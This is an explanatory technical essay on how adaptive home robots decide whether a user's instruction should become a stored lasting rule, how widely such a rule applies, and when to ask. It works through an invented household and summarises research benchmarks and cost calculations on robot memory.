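# Which user instructions an adaptive home robot should refuse to learn as permanent preferences

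## How a home robot turns an instruction into a lasting rule

An adaptive home robot does physical work in a household and changes how it does that work over time, based on what people tell it and what it observes of them. Most instructions, such as "fetch the glasses" or "leave that door open", apply only to the moment, but a few should still hold next week. For each instruction, the robot must therefore decide separately whether to carry it out and whether to let it change what the robot does from then on. A harmless request can make a bad permanent rule. For example, "don't let anyone in" is sensible on the afternoon the floor is wet, and the robot can follow it that day without remembering it as a lasting preference.

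### What home robots do in late 2026

Few such robots work in homes yet, and people still control much of what they do. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, rents out humanoids to clean homes for $30 an hour in a pilot open to 1,000 households, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026). The robots vacuum, clean kitchen counters and take out the trash. A person at a central location operates each one with help from AI and decides when to let it do a task alone, as Maxam reports in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (2026). Tau's chief executive, Alex Koch, says this is because today's AI cannot fully control a humanoid by itself. Ken Goldberg, an engineering professor at Berkeley, doubts that the robots can do anything close to a useful job of cleaning a house.

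The best-known product is NEO, a humanoid from the Californian company 1X. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025), in *NEO Home Robot*, offered it for $20,000, or $499 a month, with first deliveries in 2026. They promised that from the first day it could do modest tasks like opening doors for guests, fetching items and turning off the lights at night. For a chore NEO does not know, the owner can book a 1X employee to guide the robot remotely, and the robot learns from the session. In early November 2026, Koetsier still called NEO "upcoming" in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (2026) and noted that laundry and fetching drinks remain very hard for current robots. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, similarly describes NEO's hands as impressive hardware that still lacks reliable autonomy.

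In China, GigaAI has put the first 100 of its SeeLight S1 robots into household testing. Shen and Du (2026), in *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, describe one heating chicken and serving breakfast in under eight minutes, though in a model apartment. A much simpler robot may be more relevant here. In Durham, New Hampshire, a university laboratory is testing a wheeled robot called Stretch 4 in the home of Brenda and Brian Marquis. Brian has dementia. According to ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), the robot rolls out several times a day to ask whether Brian wants to exercise, or to remind him to eat lunch or drink water. Somebody had to set this routine, which is already a lasting part of a vulnerable person's day.

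1X tells buyers little about NEO's memory. Its product page, *NEO*, has one line on the feature: "Retains information to personalize your experience." In the launch post, Jang and colleagues add that NEO can recall past context across conversations and adapt its responses over time, mentioning grocery lists, birthday reminders and progress in language lessons. They do not explain which remarks the robot keeps, from whom, or for how long. To see how such a mechanism works, one has to look at research systems, whose designers publish their file formats and prompts.

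### An example household, and some terms

In an invented household, four people talk to the robot. Ruth is 79, and the flat is hers. Her daughter Ana pays for the robot and holds its main account, which makes Ana its *administrator*. Ana's son Leo is 9. Ruth's carer, Pavel, comes on weekdays.

A *one-off command* is an instruction meant for a single occasion, as when Pavel wants the hall light left on tonight because an electrician is coming late. A *standing instruction* is one the speaker intends to apply on later occasions until withdrawn. An *inferred habit* is a pattern the robot infers from behaviour and nobody has stated, such as Ruth going to bed at ten. A *stored rule* is anything in the robot's memory that changes what it does later, whether a person stated it or the robot inferred it.

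What a home robot stores can differ from what the speaker meant. The robot can mistakenly turn a one-off command into a stored rule, or lose a standing instruction overnight. The *storage check* is the step that determines whether an instruction becomes a stored rule. *Obeying without storing* means carrying out an instruction now without changing later behaviour.

### One sentence, followed for a week

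On a Monday afternoon Ruth tells the robot, "From now on, when you turn the lights off at night, leave the hall one on." The next Monday she asks only for the lights to go off, and the robot leaves the hall light on. *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that illustrates the steps needed between those two requests. The researchers built it around a laboratory robot arm that makes sandwiches and packs bags, and tested it on the arm and in simulation. Ruth's example applies the system to a home, where the steps are the same.

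The system first needs to know who is speaking. According to 1X, NEO recognises when someone is addressing it, which is different from recognising who that person is. CarryOn uses a crude method. It treats the last person to give a name as the active user, and acts for a default user if nobody has given one. In Ruth's flat, Ruth might give her name at breakfast, and Pavel might arrive later and give instructions without introducing himself. The robot would then save anything it keeps from his instructions under Ruth's name.

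A planner then decides what the robot should do. The planner is a vision-language model, which takes images and text and can plan a robot's actions. It receives the request, the camera images, the contents of memory and the results of earlier steps. It returns a short reply for the user and a list of subtasks, each assigned to a part of the system that can perform it. Writing to memory is a subtask, just as moving a piece of toast is. Wang and colleagues also instruct the planner not to move the arm when a person has only stated a preference. So when Ruth states her preference on Monday, the robot should acknowledge it briefly, save one memory entry and leave the lights alone.

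The entry goes into a plain text file, one per user, with short "key: value" lines under headings for identity, habits and preferences, standing prohibitions, and objects the person owns. A new value for a key replaces the old one. After each plan finishes, a background summariser also reads the recent conversation and files any lasting facts that the planner missed. Like the planner, it is instructed to leave out temporary wishes. The summariser outputs only the facts it files, so a rule can take effect after the conversation has ended without the robot telling the person whose words prompted it.

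A robot can form a lasting rule even when the user hasn't given an instruction. In one example from the CarryOn tests, a user called Bob says that he takes his charger everywhere, even to the gym, and that he has to leave by five today. The system stores the charger remark as a habit and discards the departure time. By the terms above, the habit is stated rather than inferred. From then on, the charger goes into Bob's bag. A storage check that covers only imperatives would miss such rules.

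A week later, Ruth asks for the lights to be turned off. For every request, CarryOn gives the planner all users' files, each labelled with its owner's name, and the prompt restricts the planner to the facts in the asker's file. If Pavel asks instead, and the robot correctly identifies him, it turns off Ruth's hall light too, because her rule applies only when she asks, even though it was about her hall.

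*A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes PHILIA, a system that runs on robots made by the company Astribot and takes its memory from OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant program. PHILIA searches its memory for entries whose meaning seems relevant to the request and reads only those, instead of loading the whole memory. This keeps the working text short, but a correctly stored rule can have no effect because a particular search failed to find it.

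In the last step, CarryOn's planner sends each physical subtask to a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a short instruction into movements. This model receives the subtask but not the profile, so Ruth's rule would work entirely by changing the list of subtasks, which would include the kitchen and living-room lights and leave out the hall. The published sandwich plans change in the same way. For a user on file as vegetarian, "Make me a sandwich" produces toast, lettuce, toast. After the user revises the diet, the same instruction produces toast, ham, lettuce, toast. PHILIA also checks authorisation, confirmation and the robot's readiness before anything moves.

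Wang and colleagues had users state a preference in one conversation, restarted the program, and then asked only for a sandwich. All 24 subtasks sent out by the planner were correct. When users had changed the preference in a further conversation, 20 of 24 were correct. In another test, the robot packed a bag for the gym or for work with two users' profiles on file, and 16 of 18 subtasks were correct. These numbers are small, and they count subtasks, several of which make up one sandwich. Restarting the program also tests only whether the saved file survives, which is much less demanding than a month of conversation with four people. Still, it seems plausible that keeping a preference is easy and that errors arise when the system has to revise one or keep two people's preferences apart. There is less evidence for PHILIA. Jin and colleagues used 483 test utterances to measure whether the system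 sends requests to the right robot skill, but they illustrated its memory only with examples, such as a user whose usual breakfast is sandwiches and espresso. They leave the evaluation of permissions for several users to future work.

### Where the learning can sit

Ruth's rule was saved in a text file, but a robot can store a rule in several places, and the place determines who can read the rule and how easily anyone can change it.

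The shortest-lived store is the current conversation. CarryOn keeps temporary instructions there and is not supposed to save them anywhere else. PHILIA also has an intermediate store, because OpenClaw keeps dated notes on each day's interactions separately from its curated files of lasting facts. Pavel's remark about the electrician might stay out of the curated file but still be in Tuesday's note, where a later search for "hall light" could find it. To obey an instruction without storing it, a robot with this design would have to keep it out of the daily notes as well as the curated file.

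Both systems store preferences in a written profile. Jin and colleagues chose readable text so that people can inspect and edit it, which they could not do with preferences stored in a model's parameters. A written profile also suits the storage check, because there is a definite moment when a line is either added to the file or left out.

A robot also keeps a record of where things are in the home. CarryOn lists objects by place in a scene file ("frying pan under pink lid: carrot") and updates it from new observations. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) had a humanoid explore an unfamiliar kitchen, save camera frames and build a three-dimensional model of the room. When a person later mentioned having forgotten some medicine, the robot used the saved frames to find the right drawer and fetched the medicine, with no additional training. In simulated rooms, CarryOn picked the right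 place to look for all 88 text requests with memory and for 77 without it, and memory cut the median time to decide from 28.6 seconds to 7.0.

The robot can check records of this kind by looking, but it cannot check preferences that way. In one CarryOn trial, the experimenters put meat under a lid where the scene file still listed a carrot. The robot lifted the lid, corrected the file, and declined to serve the meat because the user's profile said vegetarian. The camera could reveal the mistake about the carrot, but it could not have shown whether the user had started eating meat again the week before.

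Finally, a preference could end up in the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. Wang and colleagues leave the action model's weights fixed. Their system stores what it learns about handling objects in a separate library of recovery skills, which might record that the gripper should reach two centimetres lower. Jin and colleagues retrain their action models on expert demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections. None of this is meant to store anyone's preferences, but some may get in anyway. If a remote operator folds Ruth's towels in thirds because Ruth likes them that way, and the session becomes training data, her preference enters the weights without passing any storage check and is hard to remove.

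### The four outcomes

Acting and storing are separate decisions, so any instruction can end in one of four ways.

| | The robot stores a rule | The robot stores nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **It acts now** | *Do and store.* Ruth, at bedtime: "Lights off, but leave the hall one on, tonight and every night." | *Do without storing.* Pavel: "Leave the hall light on tonight, the electrician is coming late." |
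| **It does not act now** | *Store for later.* Ruth, on Monday afternoon: "From now on, when you turn the lights off at night, leave the hall one on." | *Decline both.* Leo: "Give me one of Grandma's tablets whenever I have a headache." |

Storing an instruction for later involves no refusal, since at three in the afternoon there is nothing to do yet. Carrying out an instruction without storing it is the less obvious case, because it covers two situations that feel quite different to the speaker. Pavel never wanted a rule about the hall light, but he does want one if he says, "From now on, don't bring Ruth her phone while she's eating." The robot can leave the phone where it is during this lunch but decline to make the arrangement permanent. It should then tell him so, or he will go home believing that he has set a rule.

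Choosing among the four outcomes requires deciding whether the speaker meant the instruction to last, how widely it applies, whether it may become permanent at all, who may set it for whom, and whether someone is using it against another member of the household. The questions that follow are whether a later change in behaviour is lasting or a passing phase, which wish prevails when a person's earlier and later ones conflict, how to undo a rule, and how to test that the robot stores the right things.

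## Deciding whether an instruction is meant to last

"Leave the hall light on" can mean tonight or every night, and Ruth may use the same words for both. *Over-storing* is turning a one-off command into a stored rule, and *under-storing* is failing to keep a standing instruction. Ruth will notice under-storing the next evening, when the hall is dark and she has to repeat herself, but over-storing can go unnoticed for weeks because nobody connects a light that stays on all night with something Pavel once said about an electrician.

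### Four options instead of two

A robot that can only keep or discard an instruction has to guess when the instruction is unclear. In *Remember, Verify, or Ask?*, Li, Yao and Zheng (2026) tested language models on a choice among four options. Their Memory-Clarification Boundary benchmark gives a model an earlier exchange, a candidate memory drawn from it, and a later situation in which that memory might matter. The model can store the memory permanently (*persist*), use it only now, check it against a source outside the conversation (*verify*), or ask the user about it (*clarify*).

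A model should store "I always prefer dark mode" as a lasting preference. It should not apply the citation style in "Use APA for this report" to an unrelated report. If it learns that a restaurant is open tonight, it should check again before relying on that next month. If a user says "Make it like last time" and several earlier documents fit, the model should ask which one they mean.

Whether the robot should check or ask depends on what can settle the matter. If Pavel says the back door sticks, the robot can try the door. But nothing in the flat will show whether Ruth wants the hall light on next week. Ruth is usually the only authority on how long her wishes should last, so the important addition to the storage check is asking her.

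Li and colleagues held out 70 of the benchmark's 140 scenarios for the main test. Two people from outside the team labelled these 70 without seeing the authors' labels or any model's output. They agreed on 94%, and a third person settled the rest. The final count was 18 to store, 22 to use now only, 18 to verify and 12 to clarify. By this standard, the people who wrote the scenarios had misjudged eight of the 70, or about one in nine. Where storing and a weaker action seemed equally good, the labelling rules favoured the weaker action, on the assumption that a wrong lasting memory does more harm than an unnecessary question. The authors did not measure either harm.

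### Why "always" and "today" mislead

The simplest way to decide whether to store an instruction is to look for keywords. "Always" and "from now on" would mean store, and "today" and "this time" would mean don't. Li and colleagues tried a fixed set of such rules, which got 26% of the held-out scenarios right. Storing every instruction also scores 26%, and choosing "use now only" every time scores 31%. The benchmark includes eight deliberately misleading cases, in which the usual reading of words like "always" or "today" is wrong, and such sentences are easy to find in a household.

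| Someone tells the robot | The cue word suggests | A better reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Always keep this door shut while the painters are here." | A lasting rule | It ends when the painters leave |
| "The doctor told me today to stop eating grapefruit." | Today only | It lasts until the doctor changes the advice |
| "Pavel always wants the radio off." | A lasting rule | It is second-hand, so ask Pavel |
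| "No more sugar in my tea." | Nothing | This cup or every cup, so ask |

The words are still informative when they apply to the instruction itself. *TellOnce* (2026), a paper on correcting coding assistants, gives the example of a user who has asked for concise answers. "Be detailed this time" changes only the current task, while "from now on, be more detailed" updates the stored preference. The system has to interpret what the user is rejecting and what remains acceptable, and support that reading with exact quotations from the message.

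An exception to an existing rule is harder to handle than a new one-off command. Suppose the robot has already stored Ruth's hall-light rule and she says, "All the lights off tonight, Ana has a migraine." The robot should turn off the hall light and keep the rule. *LifeFuse-Mem* (2026) treats this as the hard case for memory systems, where a temporary value conflicts with a permanent one for the same attribute. The robot has to use the temporary value now without applying it to later requests. In a profile that holds one value per key, like CarryOn's, storing the exception by mistake would also erase the rule.

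Word cues can also make a storage check look better than it is. In *Explicit State Elicitation Is Not Enough*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied a related choice, whether a model should use, ignore or update a retrieved memory, or ask about it. On their first set of 480 synthetic examples, a classifier that only weighs word frequencies got 90% right. They then wrote 160 examples in 40 matched groups of four. The current request is worded identically throughout a group, but the history behind it changes so that each version calls for a different action. Word statistics did much worse on this set, though the two tests differ in too many ways for a strict comparison. The two language models they tested, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B, got between 44% and 60% right in the main comparison and rarely solved all four versions of a group. A designer who tests a robot on sentences full of "from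 now on" and "just this once" may therefore be measuring little more than whether it recognizes those phrases.

### What a written rule achieves

CarryOn, the sandwich-making system, gives its summariser a written instruction that Wang and colleagues call the durability filter: "Only write facts that will still be true in future sessions." Each fact must rest on an explicitly stated lasting preference or a clear standing instruction. In their examples, the summariser should store "always cook 2 eggs from now on" but not "no salt this time". The filter also covers prohibitions, so "I don't want meat today" must not become a permanent ban on meat.

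This is a sensible rule, but it requires predicting what will still be true, and a statement's content alone is a poor guide to how long it will last. The rule also allows only two outcomes, writing or not writing, so the summariser can only guess how to handle "No more sugar in my tea".

Li and colleagues' results suggest that a written policy helps. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose correctly in 63% of the held-out scenarios with only a definition of each action, and in 86% with a five-rule policy. The policy was to store explicitly lasting preferences, authorised constraints and stable facts; to keep instructions with a stated limit inside that limit; to verify changing facts; to ask when it is unclear what an instruction refers to, how widely it applies or how long it lasts; and to prefer the weaker commitment if doubt remains. Under this policy, Haiku wrongly stored one item in 70 and missed two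 of the 18 it should have stored. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved less, from 81% to 84%. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that ran locally, four worked examples helped more than the rules. It scored 56% with definitions alone, 63% with the policy and 77% with the examples.

Even with the policy, the models were still weak at asking questions. Haiku asked in nine of the 12 scenarios that needed a question, Sonnet in eight and Qwen in one. With definitions alone, Qwen asked in none of the 12 and stored the instruction in seven. Storing an instruction instead of asking about it is the worst way for a home robot to fail, because the instruction becomes a rule without the user being told.

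The models did worse when they had to choose a tool to call instead of naming an action. Gemma4-E4B, another small model, fell from 63% to 16%. It called the memory-writing tool 41 times in 70, 34 of them mistakenly, and never asked the user anything. Haiku fell from 63% to 51% and Sonnet from 81% to 53%. The tool prompt lacked the five rules and used different wording, so the drop is not necessarily due to the tool format. Still, a robot like CarryOn's writes to memory by issuing an operation, much as the models did in the tool test. A high score for naming actions is weak evidence about such a robot, so its maker should test the operations it issues.

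A better policy also does not guarantee that an assistant will store the right things. In *AdaMem* (2026), an assistant revises its own written memory policy after feedback from the user. Even when explicit feedback improved the policy, the model rejected only about a fifth of the distractors, which were items the experimenters had included for it to leave out. This result seems at odds with Haiku's improvement, possibly because Li and colleagues gave their models one candidate at a time and an explicit choice, whereas an assistant that writes notes on a whole conversation has to identify each item before it can reject it.

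The benchmark is small, with seventy English scenarios, only 12 of which call for a question. Always picking the most common answer for a scenario's category would score 80%, so much of the difficulty lies in recognising the category. The Claude models tested are also well behind current ones, though a robot that processes speech on board might well run a model close in size to the local ones. Li and colleagues added 36 items drawn from real chat messages, and on these none of the local models beat always answering "use now only". Neither Claude model was tested on these items.

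The most important difference for a home robot is that it has to decide before it sees the later situation, while the benchmark's models decide after seeing it. On Monday afternoon, Ruth's robot does not know what she will ask for next Monday. *HabitusMem* (2026) describes a way to postpone the decision. The system keeps the raw log of past interactions, and a small model writes a new set of memory records for each request. Each record has a claim, evidence, scope and status, which together distinguish a lasting disposition from a one-off instruction or a withdrawn preference. In a home, this would mean keeping a log of what everyone has said. It would also make it hard to tell Ruth which rules she has set, because the list does not exist until somebody makes a request.

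### How much repetition makes a habit

When Ruth says "from now on", the robot should treat the instruction as lasting the first time, because having to repeat it would be tiresome. The robot needs stronger evidence when it infers a habit, because nobody has stated a rule.

*DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory, requires a candidate memory to meet four conditions unless it records a particular episode. The user must have stated or confirmed it, it must be about the right person, it must be likely to change some future answer or action, and it must not be easy to recover from another source. Several signals are never enough by themselves, including the word "like", the present tense, a single purchase and a single repetition. When Ruth says "I like this soup" over lunch, she is not asking to have it at every lunch. Applied strictly, the first condition would exclude all inferred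 habits until somebody confirmed them.

Other systems do store unstated habits, but only after seeing them on several occasions. *VISAGENT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from CarryOn's) describes a voice service for China's 114 telephone hotline that stores stated preferences, behavioural preferences and recent context separately. In its example, a caller books a hotel room with a king-size bed and breakfast for under 600 yuan. The service saves these details as recent context. It also lists them as behavioural preferences, but only because the caller made the same choices in several bookings. It records no stated preferences because the caller never announced a general one. The team has not yet evaluated the memory service.

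*HyperTrace* (2026) replaces the count of occasions with a sliding weight. After each session the system updates its belief in a preference:

new belief = (1 − α) × old belief + α × belief at the end of the session

The weight α depends on how much evidence the session held and how strongly that evidence favoured one explanation. If the robot starts a session with a belief of 0.2 that Ruth wants her tea before her tablets and ends it with a belief of 0.9, an α of 0.3 raises the stored belief to 0.41. If the session was short and ambiguous, with an α of 0.05, the stored belief rises only to about 0.24.

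A second check on the proposed habit can also help. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) describes a system in which a verifier checks each hypothesis about the user before the system accepts it. The verifier passed 39% of first attempts in the earliest sessions. This rose to about 74% as sessions accumulated and then levelled off, so the check was still needed even with more evidence. In a sample of 575 rejected attempts, insufficient evidence and excessive detail together accounted for 64% of the rejections. For a home robot, an overly detailed hypothesis would be "Ruth wants the blue cup on Tuesdays", inferred from two Tuesdays.

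At the opposite extreme, *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026) has a robot form rules after one day. From video of a person at a desk, the robot lists triggers and actions, such as bringing an object the person may need next, before the person has given any feedback. This may be reasonable for its setting, since an unwanted item, such as cereal, is easy to put back. But in a home, acting on a habit so early can make the evidence for it unreliable. If the robot brings milk every morning, Ruth will probably drink some, and the robot will count that as confirmation.

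Repetition can also make a rule too hard to change. *BehaviorMem* (2026) builds profiles from shopping records and replaces a stored value with a conflicting one only if the new value has strictly higher confidence. A stored value that has reached the maximum confidence of 5 therefore can't be replaced this way. Repeated requests may also share a temporary cause. If the electrician comes every evening for a week, Pavel will ask for the hall light five times without wanting a permanent rule.

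### When a question is worth asking

The robot could ask about every unclear instruction, but questions are a burden too. A short calculation shows when one is worth it. Let *p* be the chance that the speaker meant the instruction to last. Let *W* be the cost of storing a rule that nobody wanted, *M* the cost of missing a rule that somebody did want, and *Q* the cost of a question. The expected cost of each option, meaning its average cost over many such cases, is then:

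- storing without asking: (1 − *p*) × *W*
- obeying without storing: *p* × *M*
- asking: *Q*

Asking is better than obeying once when *Q* is less than *pM*, or when *p* is above *Q*/*M*. Asking is better than storing when *Q* is less than (1 − *p*)*W*, or when *p* is below 1 − *Q*/*W*.

Suppose Ruth says on a Sunday morning, "Don't wake me for breakfast." If the robot wrongly stores this as a rule, she could miss breakfast for days, so we set *W* at 10. If it fails to store a rule she did want, it wakes her once more and she repeats herself, so we set *M* at 1. We count the bother of a question as 0.5. With *p* as the probability that she wants a lasting rule, the robot should obey just for that day if *p* is below 0.5, ask if it is between 0.5 and 0.95, and store the rule without asking if it is above 0.95.

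For the hall light, by contrast, a light left on by mistake is about as annoying as a dark hall, so *W* is 1. Both thresholds are then 0.5, so there is no range in which the robot should ask. It should act on whichever interpretation seems more likely. The table compares the two cases at four levels of confidence.

| Chance that it was meant to last | Breakfast: store / obey once / ask | Best choice | Hall light: store / obey once / ask | Best choice |
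|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 7.0 / 0.30 / 0.5 | Obey once | 0.70 / 0.30 / 0.5 | Obey once |
| 0.60 | 4.0 / 0.60 / 0.5 | Ask | 0.40 / 0.60 / 0.5 | Store |
| 0.92 | 0.8 / 0.92 / 0.5 | Ask | 0.08 / 0.92 / 0.5 | Store |
| 0.97 | 0.3 / 0.97 / 0.5 | Store | 0.03 / 0.97 / 0.5 | Store |

In the breakfast case, asking is most useful at *p* = *W*/(*W* + *M*), or about 0.91, where storing the instruction and obeying it once would be equally bad. The robot is most uncertain at *p* = 0.5, but asking only starts to be worthwhile there. A robot that asks only when *p* is near 0.5 would therefore skip the question when it is most useful.

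By the same formula, asking is never worthwhile if the annoyance of a question, *Q*, is above *WM*/(*W* + *M*), which is also about 0.91 for breakfast. The fourth question of a morning may well annoy Ruth that much, and then the robot should go back to choosing between obeying an instruction once and storing it.

The calculation assumes that the answer is reliable, but Ruth may say "yes, yes" to end the conversation, or Leo may answer for her. Suppose that one answer in ten is wrong and the robot follows it. The expected loss from asking is then *Q* plus a tenth of the loss from the resulting mistake, and for breakfast the range in which the robot should ask shrinks from 0.50–0.95 to roughly 0.79–0.93. If a person's answers are often unreliable, as with some people who have dementia, asking may not help at all. With *W* at 10, the cautious default in that case is to obey once unless the evidence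 is very strong.

In the same calculation, each repeated request raises *p*. Among Li and colleagues' 36 items from real chats, the labellers marked seven as lasting and 21 as temporary. That ratio gives a starting *p* of 0.25, although requests to a robot may differ. If Ruth is four and a half times as likely to repeat a request when she wants a lasting rule as when she doesn't, *p* rises to 0.60 at the second request, 0.87 at the third and 0.97 at the fourth. For breakfast, the robot would obey the first request without storing it, ask at the second, and store the rule without asking only if it had still not asked by the fourth. It would store the hall-light rule at the second request. These steps assume that the repetitions are independent, which they may not be, as in the electrician's week.

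### What studies of asking have found

In *ADAPT*, Patel, Puig and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models ask enough questions about a user's preferences. In their text simulation of a home, an agent prepares breakfast for one of 16 simulated people. Each person has about 14 preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food, which the agent can learn only by asking. The models asked too few questions and followed the answers poorly. Patel and colleagues then trained a model to imitate a teacher that knew the preferences, adding a question to the training data when its answer would have made the teacher's next action easier to predict. For simulated people not included in its training, the model satisfied preferences at a rate 6.1 percentage points higher than an untrained model that reasoned step by step.

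An assistant can serve users better by asking fewer questions. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that keeps several weighted guesses about what the user wants. Before asking a question, it simulates possible answers, estimates how well it could act after each one, and asks only if the expected gain outweighs the penalty for asking. On the ADAPT benchmark, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences, against 44% for the trained model, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also scored about six points higher than an assistant that always asked.

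In that study's question-answering test, where users could easily correct a wrong answer, the assistant asked fewer questions because acting and being corrected was often no more burdensome than asking. A home robot can use this by saying aloud what it has stored, for example "I'll leave the hall light on every night from now on." If Ruth can object at once, *W* falls, and many questions become unnecessary. In the same study, ordinary reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications when set to higher reasoning effort. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models used the extra effort to compose a better answer instead of considering whether they needed more information. A more capable planner will therefore not necessarily ask better questions.

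ADAPT and the value-of-information study both concern how to do today's task. The user's answer to a question about today may or may not apply on other days. If the robot asks "How would you like your eggs?" and Ruth says "scrambled", it knows what to cook today but not whether to cook the same thing tomorrow. To decide whether to store her answer as a lasting preference, the robot needs to ask a question about time, such as "Just today, or every morning?"

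*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens after the answer goes into memory. If the paper's system, PAHF, has nothing relevant in memory, it asks the user before acting and stores the answer. It then acts, and revises its memory if the user objects. In the running example, Kate says on the first day that she would like a Coke. The robot brings Coke again on the second day, but she is sleepy and prefers tea when she is sleepy. By the third day she has switched to coffee, so tea is wrong too.

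The experimenters simulated 40 users of a household and office robot, let the agents learn, and tested them without further feedback. They then changed the users' preferences, let the agents learn again, and ran a second test.

| What the agent could use | Tasks right, first test | Tasks right after preferences changed |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Memory and questions before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% |
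| Memory and corrections after acting | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Memory, questions and corrections | 70.5% | 68.8% |

After the change, the agent that could only ask beforehand did worse than one with no memory. Once it had recorded a preference as certain, it no longer saw any ambiguity and stopped asking. An agent that learned only from corrections did nearly as well in these tests as one that also asked questions, but it had to learn by making mistakes, and asking questions reduced those early on. Learning by mistakes may be acceptable for a harmless rule, but not for Ruth's breakfast. The users were also language models that reliably said when something was wrong, whereas a tired person may just put up with the Coke.

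People also differ in how much they mind questions, so *Q* is a preference too. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants can learn it. They simulated four users, modelled on television characters, over 99 sessions and four months. Each user had preferences on 14 aspects of the interaction, including when the assistant should act alone and how it should ask for missing information. Assistants without memory picked the right setting 49.6% of the time, barely above the 45.2% expected by chance. Assistants that read a whole memory file reached 59.2%. Three systems that search memory for relevant entries stayed at about 50%. In a sample of cases, these systems gave the model an applicable preference in 7 of 334, compared with 60 of 111 for the file.

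The file also led assistants to carry preferences from work into private life and the other way round. When the experimenters stated the right setting outright, the assistants selected it almost every time. This suggests that a home robot should ask Ruth once how many questions she will tolerate, rather than try to work it out from her sighs. It should keep her answer as a visible setting and give that setting to the planner at every storage check. The maker still has to test how the robot acts on the setting, because assistants that had correctly selected a setting for gathering information step by step or in a structured way often still asked too little and filled the gaps with assumptions.

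## Deciding how widely an instruction applies

The robot takes a hot pan off the cooker and puts it on the wooden shelf next to it. "Don't put that there," says Ruth. If she means this to last, the robot should store a rule, but it still has to work out what "that" and "there" cover, and several quite different rules fit the event equally well.

| Possible rule | What goes wrong if Ruth meant something else |
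|---|---|
| Never put this pan on this shelf | Tomorrow the robot puts a hot casserole there |
| Never put any pan on this shelf | Clean, cold pans have nowhere to go |
| Never put anything on this shelf | The shelf stays empty and nobody knows why |
| Never put hot things on wood | A cold bowl still gets in her way, if she only wanted room to work |
| Keep the shelf clear at this hour | A hot pan scorches it at some other hour |
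| Keep pans off the shelf when working for Ruth | The robot scorches it when Pavel cooks |

The object, the place, the person and the time can each be read narrowly or widely, which gives at least 16 possible rules. The most likely reason, heat, does not appear in the sentence. The robot has to get the missing information from general knowledge, later events or Ruth. It can also write the rule too broadly, or write it well and later apply it where it does not belong.

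### Generalising from a few examples

Early work mostly tried to make robots generalise more. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that picks things up off the floor and puts them where its owner wants them. The owner gives a few examples: yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer, dark purple and black shirts in the closet. A language model summarises these as "light-coloured clothes in the drawer, dark-coloured clothes in the closet" and uses the summary to place objects it has no example for.

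On 96 written scenarios, with two examples for each drawer or shelf, the model put 91.2% of new objects in the right place when it first summarized the examples, and 78.5% when it didn't. It got 45.6% with no examples and 97.5% with a summary written by a person. The real robot put away 85.0% of objects correctly. Some older language models did worse because their summaries tended to list the example objects, which doesn't help with new ones.

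*Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback* (Patel and Chernova, 2024) gives a better idea of how many narrow rules a robot would need. Five older adults each said whether a robot should do 74 to 85 household tasks now, do them later, remind the person about them, or leave them alone. The five didn't agree much. Writing out their wishes as explicit rules would have taken 76.5 rules for every 100 situations.

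A system that learned such rules from 40 examples could match them to only 17% of new cases. It got another 29% right because its default, doing the task immediately, happened to be correct. The same default caused most of its errors, in which the robot did something the person didn't want done. The safety of a narrow prohibition therefore depends on what the robot does in cases the prohibition doesn't cover.

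Patel and Chernova's own system, TAACo, describes each task by concepts such as "makes a lot of noise" or "fragile". GPT-4 scores how well each concept fits the task, and a small network trained on one person's feedback learns which concepts matter to that person. With 40 examples, TAACo chose correctly 71% of the time and did something prohibited in 9% of cases. When the researchers left people's explanations out of the training, accuracy fell to 64.4%.

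The concepts can be wrong too. GPT-4 scored pots as involving an open flame, so the robot would not put them away. When the researchers corrected the scores using the participants' explanations, accuracy rose to 89%. For Ruth's shelf, this suggests that asking "Because it's hot?" is more useful than asking "Which pans?"

A robot learning from demonstrations easily comes to rely on features that merely happened to be present. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024), Peng, Bobu and colleagues address this problem with a language model. When a person's behaviour changes, the model proposes hidden preferences that could explain the change, and it can ask the person when the preference is unclear. The robot then attends only to the features relevant to the most likely preference.

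Current models still often get this kind of inference wrong. Xu, Yang and colleagues, in *Inferring the Unspoken*, showed models three demonstrations of a simulated person's habits and then gave them a vague instruction in a new scene. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working from video, identified the right preference 58% of the time, and its plans were on average 16.6 edits away from the correct sequence of actions. The average fell to 8.4 edits when the model had to state the preference in words before planning, and to 5.2 when the researchers gave it the true preference.

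What it learned also transferred only partly to other rooms. For preferences about task order, its accuracy was 68% in the room used for the demonstrations and 52% in a different one. GPT-5.5, which read text logs instead of watching video, fell only from 87% to 78%.

A rule in words therefore generalizes better to new cases, and Ruth can also read it. But in both this test and TidyBot's, some learned preference always applies to the new case, so a robot that never considered setting its rules aside would score just as well.

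### Choosing which stored rules apply

*Interpreting User Requests in the Context of Natural Language Standing Instructions* (Moghe, Xia and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model can tell which of a user's standing instructions apply to a request. Its dataset, NLSI, pairs each conversation with a profile of about ten instructions, of which about two are relevant. The model has to pick those out and then produce the right command for a booking or search service. In some of the 2,040 test cases, no instruction applies. In others, an instruction conflicts with the user's current request, and the model should follow the request.

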